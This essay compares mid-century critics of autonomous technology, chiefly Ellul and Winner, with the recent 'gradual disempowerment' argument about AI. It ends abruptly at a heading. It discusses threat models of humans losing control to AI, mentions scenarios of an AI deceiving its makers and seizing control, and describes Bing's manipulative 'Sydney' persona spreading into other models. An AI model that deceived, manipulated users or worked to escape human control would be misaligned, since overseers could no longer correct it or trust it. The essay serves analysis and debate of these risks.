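# Gradual disempowerment, competitive traps and the older critique of autonomous technology

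## The older critics, the recent argument and how the two can be related

Autonomous technology is the claim that technology as a whole develops by its own rules and that human purposes do not steer it. Several European and American writers defended versions of this claim between the late 1940s and the 1970s. Gradual disempowerment, a newer idea from the literature on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), is the permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people step by step, without any machine rebelling. Both ideas have to explain how technical change as a whole could be beyond anyone's control when people choose every step, as when an engineer picks a design, a firm buys it and a legislature allows it.

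In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) observed that many scholars of his day contradicted themselves about whether people can choose the course of technological change. The political scientist David Apter compared modernisation to the rock that Sisyphus pushes uphill forever, which leaves little room for choice, but also wrote that to be modern is to see life as "alternatives, preferences and choices". Pessimists contradicted themselves too. Jacques Ellul, the French critic whose work was Winner's starting point, described technical progress as unstoppable, then told his American readers that it would take this course only if people failed to pull themselves together.

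The usual way to reconcile autonomous technology with human choice was to say that people choose freely within limits set by technical development. Winner thought this helped little, since a freedom that can only choose "the next step in the logic of technical expansion" is an odd kind of freedom.

A better answer separates individual decisions from their combined result. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim treated a country's suicide rate as a fact in its own right. Each death follows from one person's decision, yet private motives do not explain the rate. Winner showed that Ellul reasoned about technical progress in much the same way. Hanks and Hanks (2015) give plainer examples in *From Technological Autonomy to Technological Bluff*. They grant that nothing required the personal computer industry to grow up around San Jose, but say that the people who built it worked inside a larger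 system that made some moves sensible and others pointless. Once families live in scattered houses far from shops, work and schools, subways stop making sense, and this can happen without anyone deciding against them.

This answer risks being circular, because a theorist who begins by leaving out individual decisions will of course find that individuals count for little. Winner made that complaint against theorists who treat technology as an evolving species with people as its carriers, and he asked whether it also applied to Ellul. The claim therefore needs a mechanism that explains how people's free choices add up to a direction nobody chose. Much of the difference between the older and the recent writers lies in the mechanism they offer.

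### The critics, from 1863 to 1977

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist, published an early version of the argument in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, on 13 June 1863. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared under the name Cellarius and applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. Butler wrote that all machines descend from the lever, and the watch from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that usefulness to people drives the evolution of machines, as natural selection drives that of plants and animals. Because more men spend their lives tending and improving machines every day, he thought people were breeding their own successors, under whom they would live about as well as horses and dogs live under people. He ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if his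 readers found this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had begun. The letter is at least half a joke (he imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"), so it is poor evidence of what Butler expected, but its argument is surprisingly complete.

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), an American mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In the book that gave the field its name, written in 1947, he judged that if he and his colleagues tried to suppress their work, they would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He feared that the new techniques would help to concentrate power in unscrupulous hands, and he saw only a very slight hope that their benefits would outweigh this.

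Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) taught the history and sociology of institutions at Bordeaux. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, he took his sociology largely from Karl Marx and his answers about life and death from Protestant Christianity. The Vichy government dismissed him from his university post in 1940, and he then helped Jewish families and resistance fighters reach safety. After the war he sat on the Bordeaux city council for less than a year, which convinced him that politicians are powerless against bureaucracy. His main book, *La Technique* (1954), appeared in English in 1964 as *The Technological Society*. It is about technique, his word for all methods, including machines, that are chosen by reason for their efficiency in any field of activity. Ellul accepted that people govern particular technologies, but he feared that the whole complex had outgrown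 human control and was eroding the freedom and responsibility people would need to do anything about it.

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) cared less about what machines do than about the way of seeing that comes with them. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) he argued that modern technology makes everything appear as stock held ready for use. A river becomes a supply of water power, and in the end people look like a supply too. Winner quotes a later work, *Discourse on Thinking*, in which Heidegger held that the forces of technology had long since passed beyond human will and "outgrown" the human capacity for decision. Heidegger recommended a calmer, more detached attitude to technical things but offered no programme for regaining control. He joined the Nazi party in 1933, and his case is one reason to take seriously Winner's warning that ideas of runaway technology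 have sometimes been associated with antimodern and even fascist philosophies.

Herbert Marcuse (1898–1979) was a German-American philosopher of the Frankfurt School, a group of unorthodox Marxists. He argued in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that advanced industrial society satisfies people so well with goods that they can no longer imagine living differently. He and Ellul agree that people can have plenty of choices without substantial freedom. Hanks and Hanks illustrate this with a shopper choosing among fifty flavours of soda and forty kinds of breakfast cereal.

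Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), an American historian of cities and technology, used the word "megamachine" for a society that works as one machine with people for parts. He set out the idea in the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), and feared that the modern West was building another megamachine, far more powerful than those of the pyramid-building states. Mumford often sounds less fatalistic than Ellul. He believed the West could return to an older, humane tradition of science and technology, though he thought this would take something like a "spontaneous religious conversion".

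Winner's book gathers these writers and many others. He complained that the theme had never received enough attention in political theory. He used "autonomous technology" as a label for any view that technology is somehow out of human control. He found such views among novelists, physicists and economists, and in Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner sorted the views by what they claim. Some concern the pace of change and its unforeseen effects, and others its roots in Western thought or the rule of experts. He gave most space to large technical systems, to which people end up adapting their aims, and he also asked who is responsible when a complicated system does harm. He wrote that whether technology is out of control depends on which claim one has in mind, and that some have more substance than others.

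Unlike the older critique, the recent argument developed largely online and among people close to AI research. In his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who blogs under that name, feared competition in which each party must give up something it values to keep up with the rest, until all have lost it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) a slow loss of control in which powerful systems pursue what people can measure at the expense of what they care about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues, extended the worry to the economy, culture and the state together, and gave the idea its present name.

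### Autonomy, selection and alignment

For Ellul and Winner, autonomy was a property of technological development as a whole. Readers today will probably associate "autonomous technology" with self-driving cars, which are autonomous in the sense that they carry out a task without a person directing them. Technology could be autonomous in Ellul's and Winner's sense even if people worked every lever, and a society could own thousands of self-driving cars and still decide by vote where they may go. Winner traced the word to Immanuel Kant, for whom a will is autonomous when it follows laws that it gives itself. The natural candidate for an outside law over technology is human will, so to call technology autonomous is to deny that human will governs it.

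People have long confused Ellul's argument about autonomous technology with the idea that machines will develop wills of their own. Winner cites the political theorist George Kateb, who scoffed at the notion that machines will develop "a volition of their own". That is a fair objection to *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film about a computer that seizes the American and Soviet defence systems, but it does not apply to Ellul. Hanks and Hanks make the confusion in the other direction. They begin with the worry about superintelligent machines that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates voiced in 2015, then move on to Ellul, even though his argument does not depend on machines being intelligent.

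Much of the recent argument relies on selection, which explains an outcome by what survived rather than by what anyone intended. Suppose ten firms run their warehouses in ten different ways, and the firms with the three cheapest methods drive the others out of business. Those three methods are now used across the industry, whatever their effects on workers, although no manager set out to change the industry. The result would have been the same if the managers had picked their methods at random.

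Butler's letter contains only half of this. His machines evolve because people choose the ones they find useful, much as dog breeders choose which dogs to breed. In the recent argument, competition also acts on the people and institutions choosing, because a firm or state that declines a useful machine loses ground to one that accepts it. This difference affects which remedies could work, since dog breeders who dislike the result can breed for something else, while a firm that changes its mind on its own mostly loses customers to its rivals.

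In AI research, "alignment" means the fit between what an AI system aims at and what people want from it. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions. An economy or a state is aligned with people to the extent that it serves them. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate action, such as voting and buying. Implicit alignment comes from the fact that firms, armies and tax offices have needed human labour and thought, which gives the people who supply them some leverage. AI could remove that need, and people would then lose that leverage.

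Winner drew a related distinction when he warned against confusing interdependence with dependence. A household depends on the electricity company, but the company could cut off that household with little effect on itself. He concluded that a technological society held together by such links would be a hierarchy, contrary to the hope that mutual need would make it a community.

### Resemblance, rediscovery and descent

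Calling the recent argument an echo of the older critique may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the two are alike, that the recent writers reached the same argument independently, or that they inherited it from the older critics.

Two arguments can resemble each other even if neither influenced the other. Establishing a resemblance requires comparing their premises about what drives the process, why individuals cannot stop it, and what would count as keeping control. A shared conclusion proves little, because the idea that technology has escaped its makers is widespread. Winner named Thomas Carlyle, Ralph Waldo Emerson, Mark Twain and George Orwell among those it had perplexed. Heidegger and Wiener, for example, both believed that nobody could halt the advance of technology. Heidegger traced this to a way of seeing the world, whereas Wiener traced it to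 rivalry, since anyone who abstains leaves the work to someone worse. Only Wiener's reason has much in common with the recent argument.

The satirist Butler offers a closer match still. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on people to build, feed and mend them, a dependence that would last until machines could reproduce by themselves. This is very nearly the account of implicit alignment and its end that Kulveit and colleagues gave 162 years later.

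Independent rediscovery adds the historical claim that the later writer reached the idea without help from the earlier one. Winner describes cases the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber collected of people working separately who arrived at the same thing at about the same time, the telegraph and photography among them. Kroeber concluded that it made little difference to society whether Alexander Graham Bell or Elisha Gray brought out the telephone in 1876, because somebody was about to. Showing that something similar happened with an idea requires the resemblance, some sign that the later author did not know the earlier work, and another route by which that author could have reached the conclusion. A writer who never cites Ellul may have absorbed his ideas through a novel, a film or a teacher, so the missing citation is weak evidence of ignorance. The alternative route is the better thing to look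 for. If an author builds the argument step by step from economics or evolutionary biology, and cites the economists and biologists, there is little left for the older critics' influence to explain.

Descent is the easiest of the three relations to prove where it exists, because it leaves written evidence. Winner wrote that his notion of autonomous technology stems most directly from Ellul, and The New Atlantis calls Marx the dominant influence on Ellul's sociology. Butler's letter can also be traced in later works. The editor of his *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays* notes its connection with the origins of *Erewhon*, his novel of 1872. Over a century after the letter, Mumford discussed it in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*. The artist Joost Rekveld says in *darwin among the machines*, a post on his website, that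 he found Butler in Mumford's book. But even a certain citation proves only that a writer knew an earlier work, not that it shaped his thinking. Mumford had been writing about machines since the 1930s and hardly needed Butler to make him worry about them.

Two arguments can also be alike because they share a source, even if neither influenced the other. In *Capital* (1867), Marx proposed that the history of human tools deserved the attention Darwin had given to the organs of plants and animals, which is close to what Butler had published four years earlier in a Christchurch newspaper. Marx probably hadn't read Butler's article, but both men named Darwin, which is enough to explain the similarity. In a smaller case, Winner and Alexander both drew on the poet Allen Ginsberg. Winner quotes Ginsberg on the "giant machine" in his opening pages, and Alexander took the figure of Moloch from Ginsberg's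 poem *Howl*. If a phrase or a mood in the two works seems alike, Ginsberg may be the reason.

The answer affects how much support the older critics lend to the newer ones. If writers in 1954 and 2025 independently reached the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence for it, but not if the later writers took it from the earlier ones. Objections apply in either case, because a bad premise damages every argument that contains it. Winner's complaint about theorists who leave out individual decisions and then conclude that individuals do not matter would count just as much against an author in 2025 who did the same without having heard of him.

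## How humans could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control for good as firms, governments and ordinary people hand over work and decisions to AI because they benefit from doing so. This could happen without either of the events that most writing on catastrophic AI risk describes, which are people misusing the technology or a machine deceiving its makers and then seizing control. The six-author paper appeared online in January 2025, and a revised version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. It is a position paper, meaning that it defends a view and reports no experiments.

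The argument has six steps:

1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, that broadly give them what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Explicit alignment, such as voting, and implicit alignment, which rests on the need for human work, keep the systems serving people.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of alignment weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
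5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them. If laws, habits and elections would keep a government decent after it stopped needing taxpayers, AI could take every job without people losing their say. Kulveit and colleagues concede that this need is hard to assess, because no one has ever seen a society without it. The final step also matters a good deal, since a society could fail most of its members and still leave a few of them in charge. The argument also requires AI to become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. If it doesn't, institutions will go on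 needing people and the argument won't apply.

### The economy

In the United States, payment for labour has made up about 60 per cent of gross domestic product, measured as income, for over a century. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of gross domestic product measured as spending. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to show that the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people.

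Their example is a cup of coffee. A customer in a rich country can count on finding one because farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas keep a long supply chain going, most of them for their own benefit. None of them has to care about her. They serve her because she has money, which she gets mainly by working. If AI does her work for less, she loses her income from work and the café loses its reason to serve her. The land, ships and machines still exist, but they go to whoever can pay, perhaps a company that wants the land for a data centre.

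Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines did not break this circle because each took over a narrow task and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate, and AI could take over that decision as well. In their simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks, so workers would get no early warning from their pay.

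The influence people exert deliberately would weaken along with their wages. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and a firm that decent people refuse to work for could use AI instead.

Four pressures would push firms to rely on AI instead of people. The most familiar is competition, because a company that waited for human approval of every investment and order would fall behind. AI is also easier to expand. Each human expert takes years to train, while a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing, which makes firms that use AI attractive to investors. The law also requires employers to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and to meet safety standards, while AI labour has few equivalent costs. Last, expecting automation can bring it about. If students and firms expect AI to take over translation, for example,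 they stop investing in translation skills, and a few years later firms need AI because too few translators are left.

Governments could remove the legal advantage fairly easily by taxing AI labour as they tax wages. Expectations are harder to deal with, because they could lead to AI taking over a profession even where people would otherwise have remained competitive.

### The state

Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that the need for taxes and soldiers pushed rulers to educate their people and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services, and those people may refuse an order or join a coup.

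The nearest existing case of a state that doesn't need its citizens is a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue more than on taxes. Its government can ignore most of the population and use the money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. It could also replace with AI the soldiers, police officers and clerks whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began. Rulers would have reasons to make these changes, since rival states would be doing the same, automated offices would cost less, and AI officials would not take bribes or build factions.

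The comparison with oil states is better evidence that people could lose influence than of how much they could lose. Every rentier state still depends on human soldiers and officials, so none shows how a state would behave without them. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, which suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, at least while the state still depends on its people in other ways.

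Elections might continue as humans lost influence. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means, until voting had little effect on what the government did. Citizens who wanted to object might need an AI system just to understand the law.

### Culture

On culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the study of cultural evolution, in which ideas, customs and beliefs compete to spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it. This has limited the damage bad ideas can do, because a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a creed in circulation without any human believers. They could also produce new variants faster than societies learn to resist them, a process that was slow for spam and online propaganda.

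An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies then took on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small. The example is also mixed, since Sydney first spread because people found it fascinating, which is how human culture has always worked.

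Culture is harder to judge than the economy because it shapes the preferences people would use to judge it. If AI-made culture persuaded people to care less about governing themselves, they might report that they were getting what they wanted.

### Why the three might not correct one another

A healthy institution might repair a failing one, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence passes through the same connections. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both politicians and public attitudes.

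Even a well-meant fix can move the problem elsewhere, which *Gradual Disempowerment* calls shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy coffee again, but they now rely on a government that no longer relies on their taxes, which gives it power over them. Similarly, if the state policed AI-made culture, officials would gain power over what citizens learn about the state. More direct democracy would give citizens more power over the state, but it would also expose the state to any influence AI-made culture had on voters.

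In the debate under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, the paper's critic asked why the economy, culture and the state would not keep one another good, since they start out good. The links between these systems could work either way, so they don't settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues rely instead on incentives that act on all three at once. Companies profit from weaker AI regulation, states fear falling behind other states, and people attached to an AI companion want others to approve of it. The spiral therefore happens only if the pressure to adopt AI is stronger than whatever keeps institutions decent now.

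### Two degrees of disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth while their share of the economy and their say in it shrink. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but whose communities remain marginal within modern states.

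Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Food could become unaffordable, for example, while entertainment stayed cheap. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or trade mainly with one another, as in the "production web" of automated companies that the AI researcher Andrew Critch has described.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way of recovering it. A rich population that had let AI run nearly everything, but could still take back control at the next election, would not qualify.

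The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a related idea, the accumulative hypothesis, in 2024. As Kulveit and colleagues quote it, AI-related harms, such as severe vulnerabilities and the erosion of economic and political structures, slowly build up and weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares this to boiling a frog. Neither account involves a single decisive seizure of power, but Kasirzadeh's society breaks down, whereas the society in *Gradual Disempowerment* may keep working smoothly for something other than its people. Making society more resilient would help against her triggering event but would do little for people whom a robust and efficient economy no longer needed. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), both accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

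### Would people still own the capital?

Wages are only one kind of income, and people who own companies, land or shares would still earn income from them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all the income of an automated economy goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition might drive them down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that.

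In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, the AI researcher Millidge (2025) uses the landed aristocracy as an example. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. The new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so aristocrats were ideally placed to remain dominant, yet within one or two centuries they had become minor figures.

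Millidge gives several reasons why landowners missed out on most of the new wealth. It came from factories instead of farmland, and mostly went to newcomers who started small and reinvested their profits. Landowners could not buy a share of everything, because most of the growth came from firms that did not yet exist. Modern index funds miss young start-ups for the same reason. Landowners also could not take all the gains as rent, because an industrialist knew far better than his landlord what a factory on a given site would earn. Finally, the people who run a business know more about it than its owners do and have more control over it.

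Millidge also calculates how quickly the original owners' share would shrink. If newcomers capture a fraction *r* of the value in each economic generation, that share after *n* generations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* at 1 per cent, it halves after 69 generations. At 50 per cent, which he thinks is nearer to what happens in practice, about 3 per cent is left after five. The formula exaggerates the speed because it treats each generation's wealth as replacing everything that came before. If older fortunes survive while the economy doubles each generation, and newcomers take half of the growth, the original owners' share still falls, but only to about 24 per cent after five generations.

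The analogy has a gap, however, because the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people who could own property, and AI systems currently cannot. The critic sees no reason why competition should change this, since an owner can let an AI run his business unsupervised and still keep the profit. If AI systems own nothing, Millidge's arithmetic only describes wealth passing from some people to others. Millidge's point about managers is harder to dismiss, because shareholders who cannot follow what their AI-run companies are doing may own them in name only, even if the law stays the same.

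One commenter on Millidge's essay also disputed its history, objecting that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the few families who are still noble today. Even if the first commenter is right, rich heirs without political power are an example of relative disempowerment. Millidge expects people to live much better than they do now while they lose control, just as a minor rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

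The objection also applies only to people who own assets. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, points out that many of the gains from AI go to private investors. When he wrote, the sultan of Oman could buy directly into xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. Trammell thinks that if the world became fully automated and stable, and fortunes passed intact to heirs, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became unusually generous.

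### Would people notice, or their AIs warn them?

Voters might see what was happening and stop it. When the paper's summary appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate on AI safety, as *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked what would prevent a politician from winning with the message "everyone is starving while we build gold statues in favor of AI gods". This is a strong objection to the idea of absolute disempowerment in a working democracy.

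This argument is weaker against relative disempowerment, in which nobody starves. A politician would then have to persuade comfortable voters to give up growth for influence they might not miss. Companies would use some of their profits to oppose the campaign, and a country that slowed down alone would fall behind the others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the slow pace reassuring, because people will understand the problem better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help them respond. But this assumes that voters would still have enough leverage by then, and that enough people would still have the skills to take work back.

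Another objection is that if everyone had a loyal, truthful AI adviser more intelligent than any human, it would presumably tell them that they were losing control and suggest what to do. The critic finds it especially hard to see how heads of state and the bosses of leading AI companies could lose power under these conditions, because they are few, would deal with one another repeatedly, and could use AI to help them reach agreements. The critic guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

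Another LessWrong reader doubted that good advice would be enough and proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that gives people what they want will not create wisdom they lack. If a user prefers not to question a cherished belief, an obedient adviser may leave it alone, and political leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available. Another reader replied that people who do listen will keep their influence, so the loss would be partial and happen only once. But if just one person in a hundred listened, human influence over the future might shrink a hundredfold.

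Defenders of the paper add that many AI systems will work for companies and ministries, whose interests do not quite match those of anyone inside them. They also imagine two rival organisations that each ask their AI to make them as powerful as possible by the end of the week, but one adds the condition that its human managers must stay in charge. The organisation without the condition will probably win, and its managers will probably lose control of it, although its AI did what they asked. How convincing this is depends on how much the condition weakens an organisation. Rivals might all agree to keep people in charge if doing so makes them only slightly weaker, and managers have a selfish reason to insist on it. They would be much more tempted to drop the condition if it meant waiting days for a human decision that AI could make in seconds.

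### Attempts to measure the effect

These disagreements would be easier to settle if anyone could measure human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular content that people create, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also propose using the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand it. But laws can grow more complex for reasons unrelated to AI, so a rise would prove little by itself.

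*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists gradual loss of control as one of six catastrophic risks. Leading AI companies usually concentrate their tests on three others: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts with individual users. It studies disempowerment in the real-world use of AI assistants and distinguishes this from deference to the assistant, which can be harmless. It also describes how small effects might add up. People will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If these teams beat people working alone, even though their work departs from human values, important work could drift away from those values well before full automation.

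*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) contains a mathematical model of one person who relies on an AI adviser. In simplified notation, its index is

D = V(alone) − E[V(advised)]

V(alone) is what the person could have achieved without the adviser, and E[V(advised)] is what they can expect to achieve after relying on it for some time. Both are measured against the person's original goals. A positive D means the advice has left them worse off by their own standards. The model leaves out cases where the adviser changes the person's goals, which are the closest to the worry about culture.

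Loss of influence is harder to describe for a whole society than for one person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but the scale is a conceptual shorthand and doesn't show how influence is divided among people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

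### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Besides measurement, they want faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent people's interests at machine speed. These delegates resemble the loyal advisers the critics rely on, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether such AIs would be enough. They also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and machines in line with human values.

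Their more immediate proposals would limit AI directly. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue progressively to support people and subsidise their participation in important industries. The tax would shift the burden to the state, which would collect and distribute the money. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to the general approach and argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

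Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost by following a rule, the more a company gains by evading it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies.

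## Ellul's self-augmenting technique compared with selection for efficiency

Kulveit and colleagues attribute the loss of human influence mainly to incentives, since firms and states that hold back from AI fall behind. Ellul, in *The Technological Society* (1954), emphasized the methods themselves. Besides machines, his "technique" includes a filing system, a pilot's training and a method of winning elections, provided each is the most efficient available at the time.

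Older societies had techniques too, such as striking a flint to make a spark. Heystee (2023) explains in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* that Ellul thought these stayed local, spread slowly and fitted into a way of life that people followed for other reasons. Modern technique took off around 1800, when five conditions coincided: long technical experience, a growing population, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to reshape, and a clear intention to apply technique widely. Ellul saw this as an accident of history that would now be hard to undo.

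### The "one best way"

Ellul called the choice between technical methods automatic. Once engineers have measured the alternatives and found that one gives better results, nobody really chooses it, any more than anyone chooses that four is greater than three. The person who signs the order is only "a device for recording effects and results". Ellul added that modern people are content with this. A union leader, for example, caused an outcry when he called productivity a social scourge during a recession, because he had put a personal judgement before the rule that factories must produce whatever they can.

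Automatism also works against people who don't use technique at all. Ellul credited Lenin with turning politics from an art that depended on talent and luck into a method that gave even a mediocre politician steady results. Opponents without a comparable method needed far more resources to keep up. Ellul also thought superior military technique let the German army hold out for three years against an enemy he put at roughly five times its strength. Anyone who meets such a rival can stick to traditional or moral means and lose, or adopt the technique and win "only by submitting irreparably to technical slavery". This is the part of the book closest to the recent argument.

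Ellul's comparison of choosing a method to choosing between three and four works only if everyone agrees on what to measure. In his own example, industrialists first concentrated production in enormous plants and later began to break them up, and some gave up high output per worker for steadier output. Ellul counted these decisions as automatic too, because the old method had turned out to be less efficient "from another point of view". But a manager who weighs output per worker against steadiness is choosing between two goals, and can't do so by arithmetic. If Ellul may change the measure afterwards, he can describe any decision as the most efficient one.

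Ellul also reported cases in which efficient machines were not adopted. Companies bought the patents on new machines and never used them, and in 1933 buyers acquired the machinery of England's largest glass factory only to destroy it. Following the American economist Thorstein Veblen, he explained that a firm can't afford to replace each machine before it has paid for itself. He concluded that automatism would eventually crush capitalism. The evidence suggests more simply that owners adopt efficient machines when it is profitable and suppress them when it isn't. A theory of selection easily explains this, because competition rewards whatever keeps a firm in business, which isn't always the technically better machine.

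### How technique grows out of itself

Ellul called the growth of technique self-augmentation. In his account, thousands of people make small improvements, as they did to the steam engine, until together they allow a large step forward. Factories organise this process with suggestion boxes for workers. By 1939, researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had all reached nearly the same point in splitting the atom. Ellul took this as a sign that the state of knowledge mattered more than any individual scientist. He thought one could almost say that anyone who worked on a ripe problem would solve it.

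A new technique also creates a need for others. Ellul's most convincing example is the waste-disposal unit in a kitchen sink. It saves housework, but the food it grinds up pollutes rivers. Bacteria can break the waste down only if they have plenty of oxygen, so engineers must now find a way to put oxygen into rivers, even though nobody who bought a disposal unit wanted to create that problem.

Ellul described self-augmentation with two laws. One holds that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation. Particular techniques may stall or disappear, but technique as a whole retreats only when a society collapses. DDT, an insecticide whose dangers to children Ellul mentions, fits this law quite well. The United States banned most uses of it in 1972, and farmers turned to other pesticides. The case also shows that the law rules out little, since replacing any abandoned technique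 counts as progress.

According to the other law, technical progress tends to be geometric, with each period multiplying the previous total. Ellul thought this happened because techniques combine. He considered propaganda a new technique made from methods of communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government. He also claimed that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half, which would be a roughly 33,000-fold increase.

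Arithmetic supports the idea that combinations multiply. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the techniques roughly quadruples the pairs. But most pairs are useless, and somebody has to find the useful ones, so the number of techniques depends on how many people are looking and how easily they can test what they find. Ellul's figure for scientists concerns the number of people looking, and it may show only that governments and firms chose to spend money on hiring more of them.

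### One connected whole

Ellul insisted that people can't keep the good techniques and discard the bad ones. His translator called this inseparability "monism", although "wholeness" would be clearer. For Ellul, a technique already is a way of using something, so he rejected the common view that only its use is good or bad. On his account, a driver who runs over his neighbour has committed a crime, but this isn't another technical use of the car.

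Policing is a more serious example. People welcome better methods of catching criminals, but these methods work best when the police know about everyone. In 1951 the head of the Paris police described files on anybody the police had ever suspected, even without legal proceedings. Ellul estimated that such files ought to cover at least half of all adult men. No party had plotted this, and he expected the most advanced surveillance to be discreet, not a reign of terror. The example partly supports him, because officials do find new uses for files they already hold. But a legislature can order the police to destroy the files, and their other methods will still work.

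Atomic energy is a weaker example. Ellul argued that researchers had to develop the bomb before they could build power stations, because peaceful use raises all the problems of the bomb and more. But physicists in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, two and a half years before the first atomic explosion, and the plutonium in that first bomb came from reactors. The bomb preceded the power station largely because a government at war was paying for it.

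Ellul holds that the techniques are inseparable and arrived in a necessary order. In the textile industry the flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, so they ran short of yarn. Hargreaves's spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, so Cartwright invented a power loom. Factories full of looms needed capital, buyers and transport, which led to new methods in finance, commerce and railways. Workers crowded into cities, where they needed town planning and then mass entertainment to make life bearable. The state grew stronger to coordinate all this. Since force alone couldn't make people work hard enough, propaganda and education had to win them over.

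The early steps in this chain follow from one another much more closely than the later ones. A shortage of yarn gives a spinner an obvious reason to want a better machine. Unhappy city dwellers might have demanded shorter hours or moved away, and the loom did not determine that they would get cinemas instead.

Ellul used "universalism" to mean that technique spreads to every country and every activity. Colonial armies and merchants carried it abroad, and conquered peoples adopted the machines partly in the hope of driving the conquerors out. He compared the meeting of technical and traditional societies to an iron pot hitting a clay one, which breaks regardless of anyone's intentions. In Europe, the port of Lavera near Marseille had to match international standards for tankers of more than 30,000 tons. French ports that unloaded these ships with small boats added about three dollars to the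 cost of each ton of crude oil.

### Autonomy

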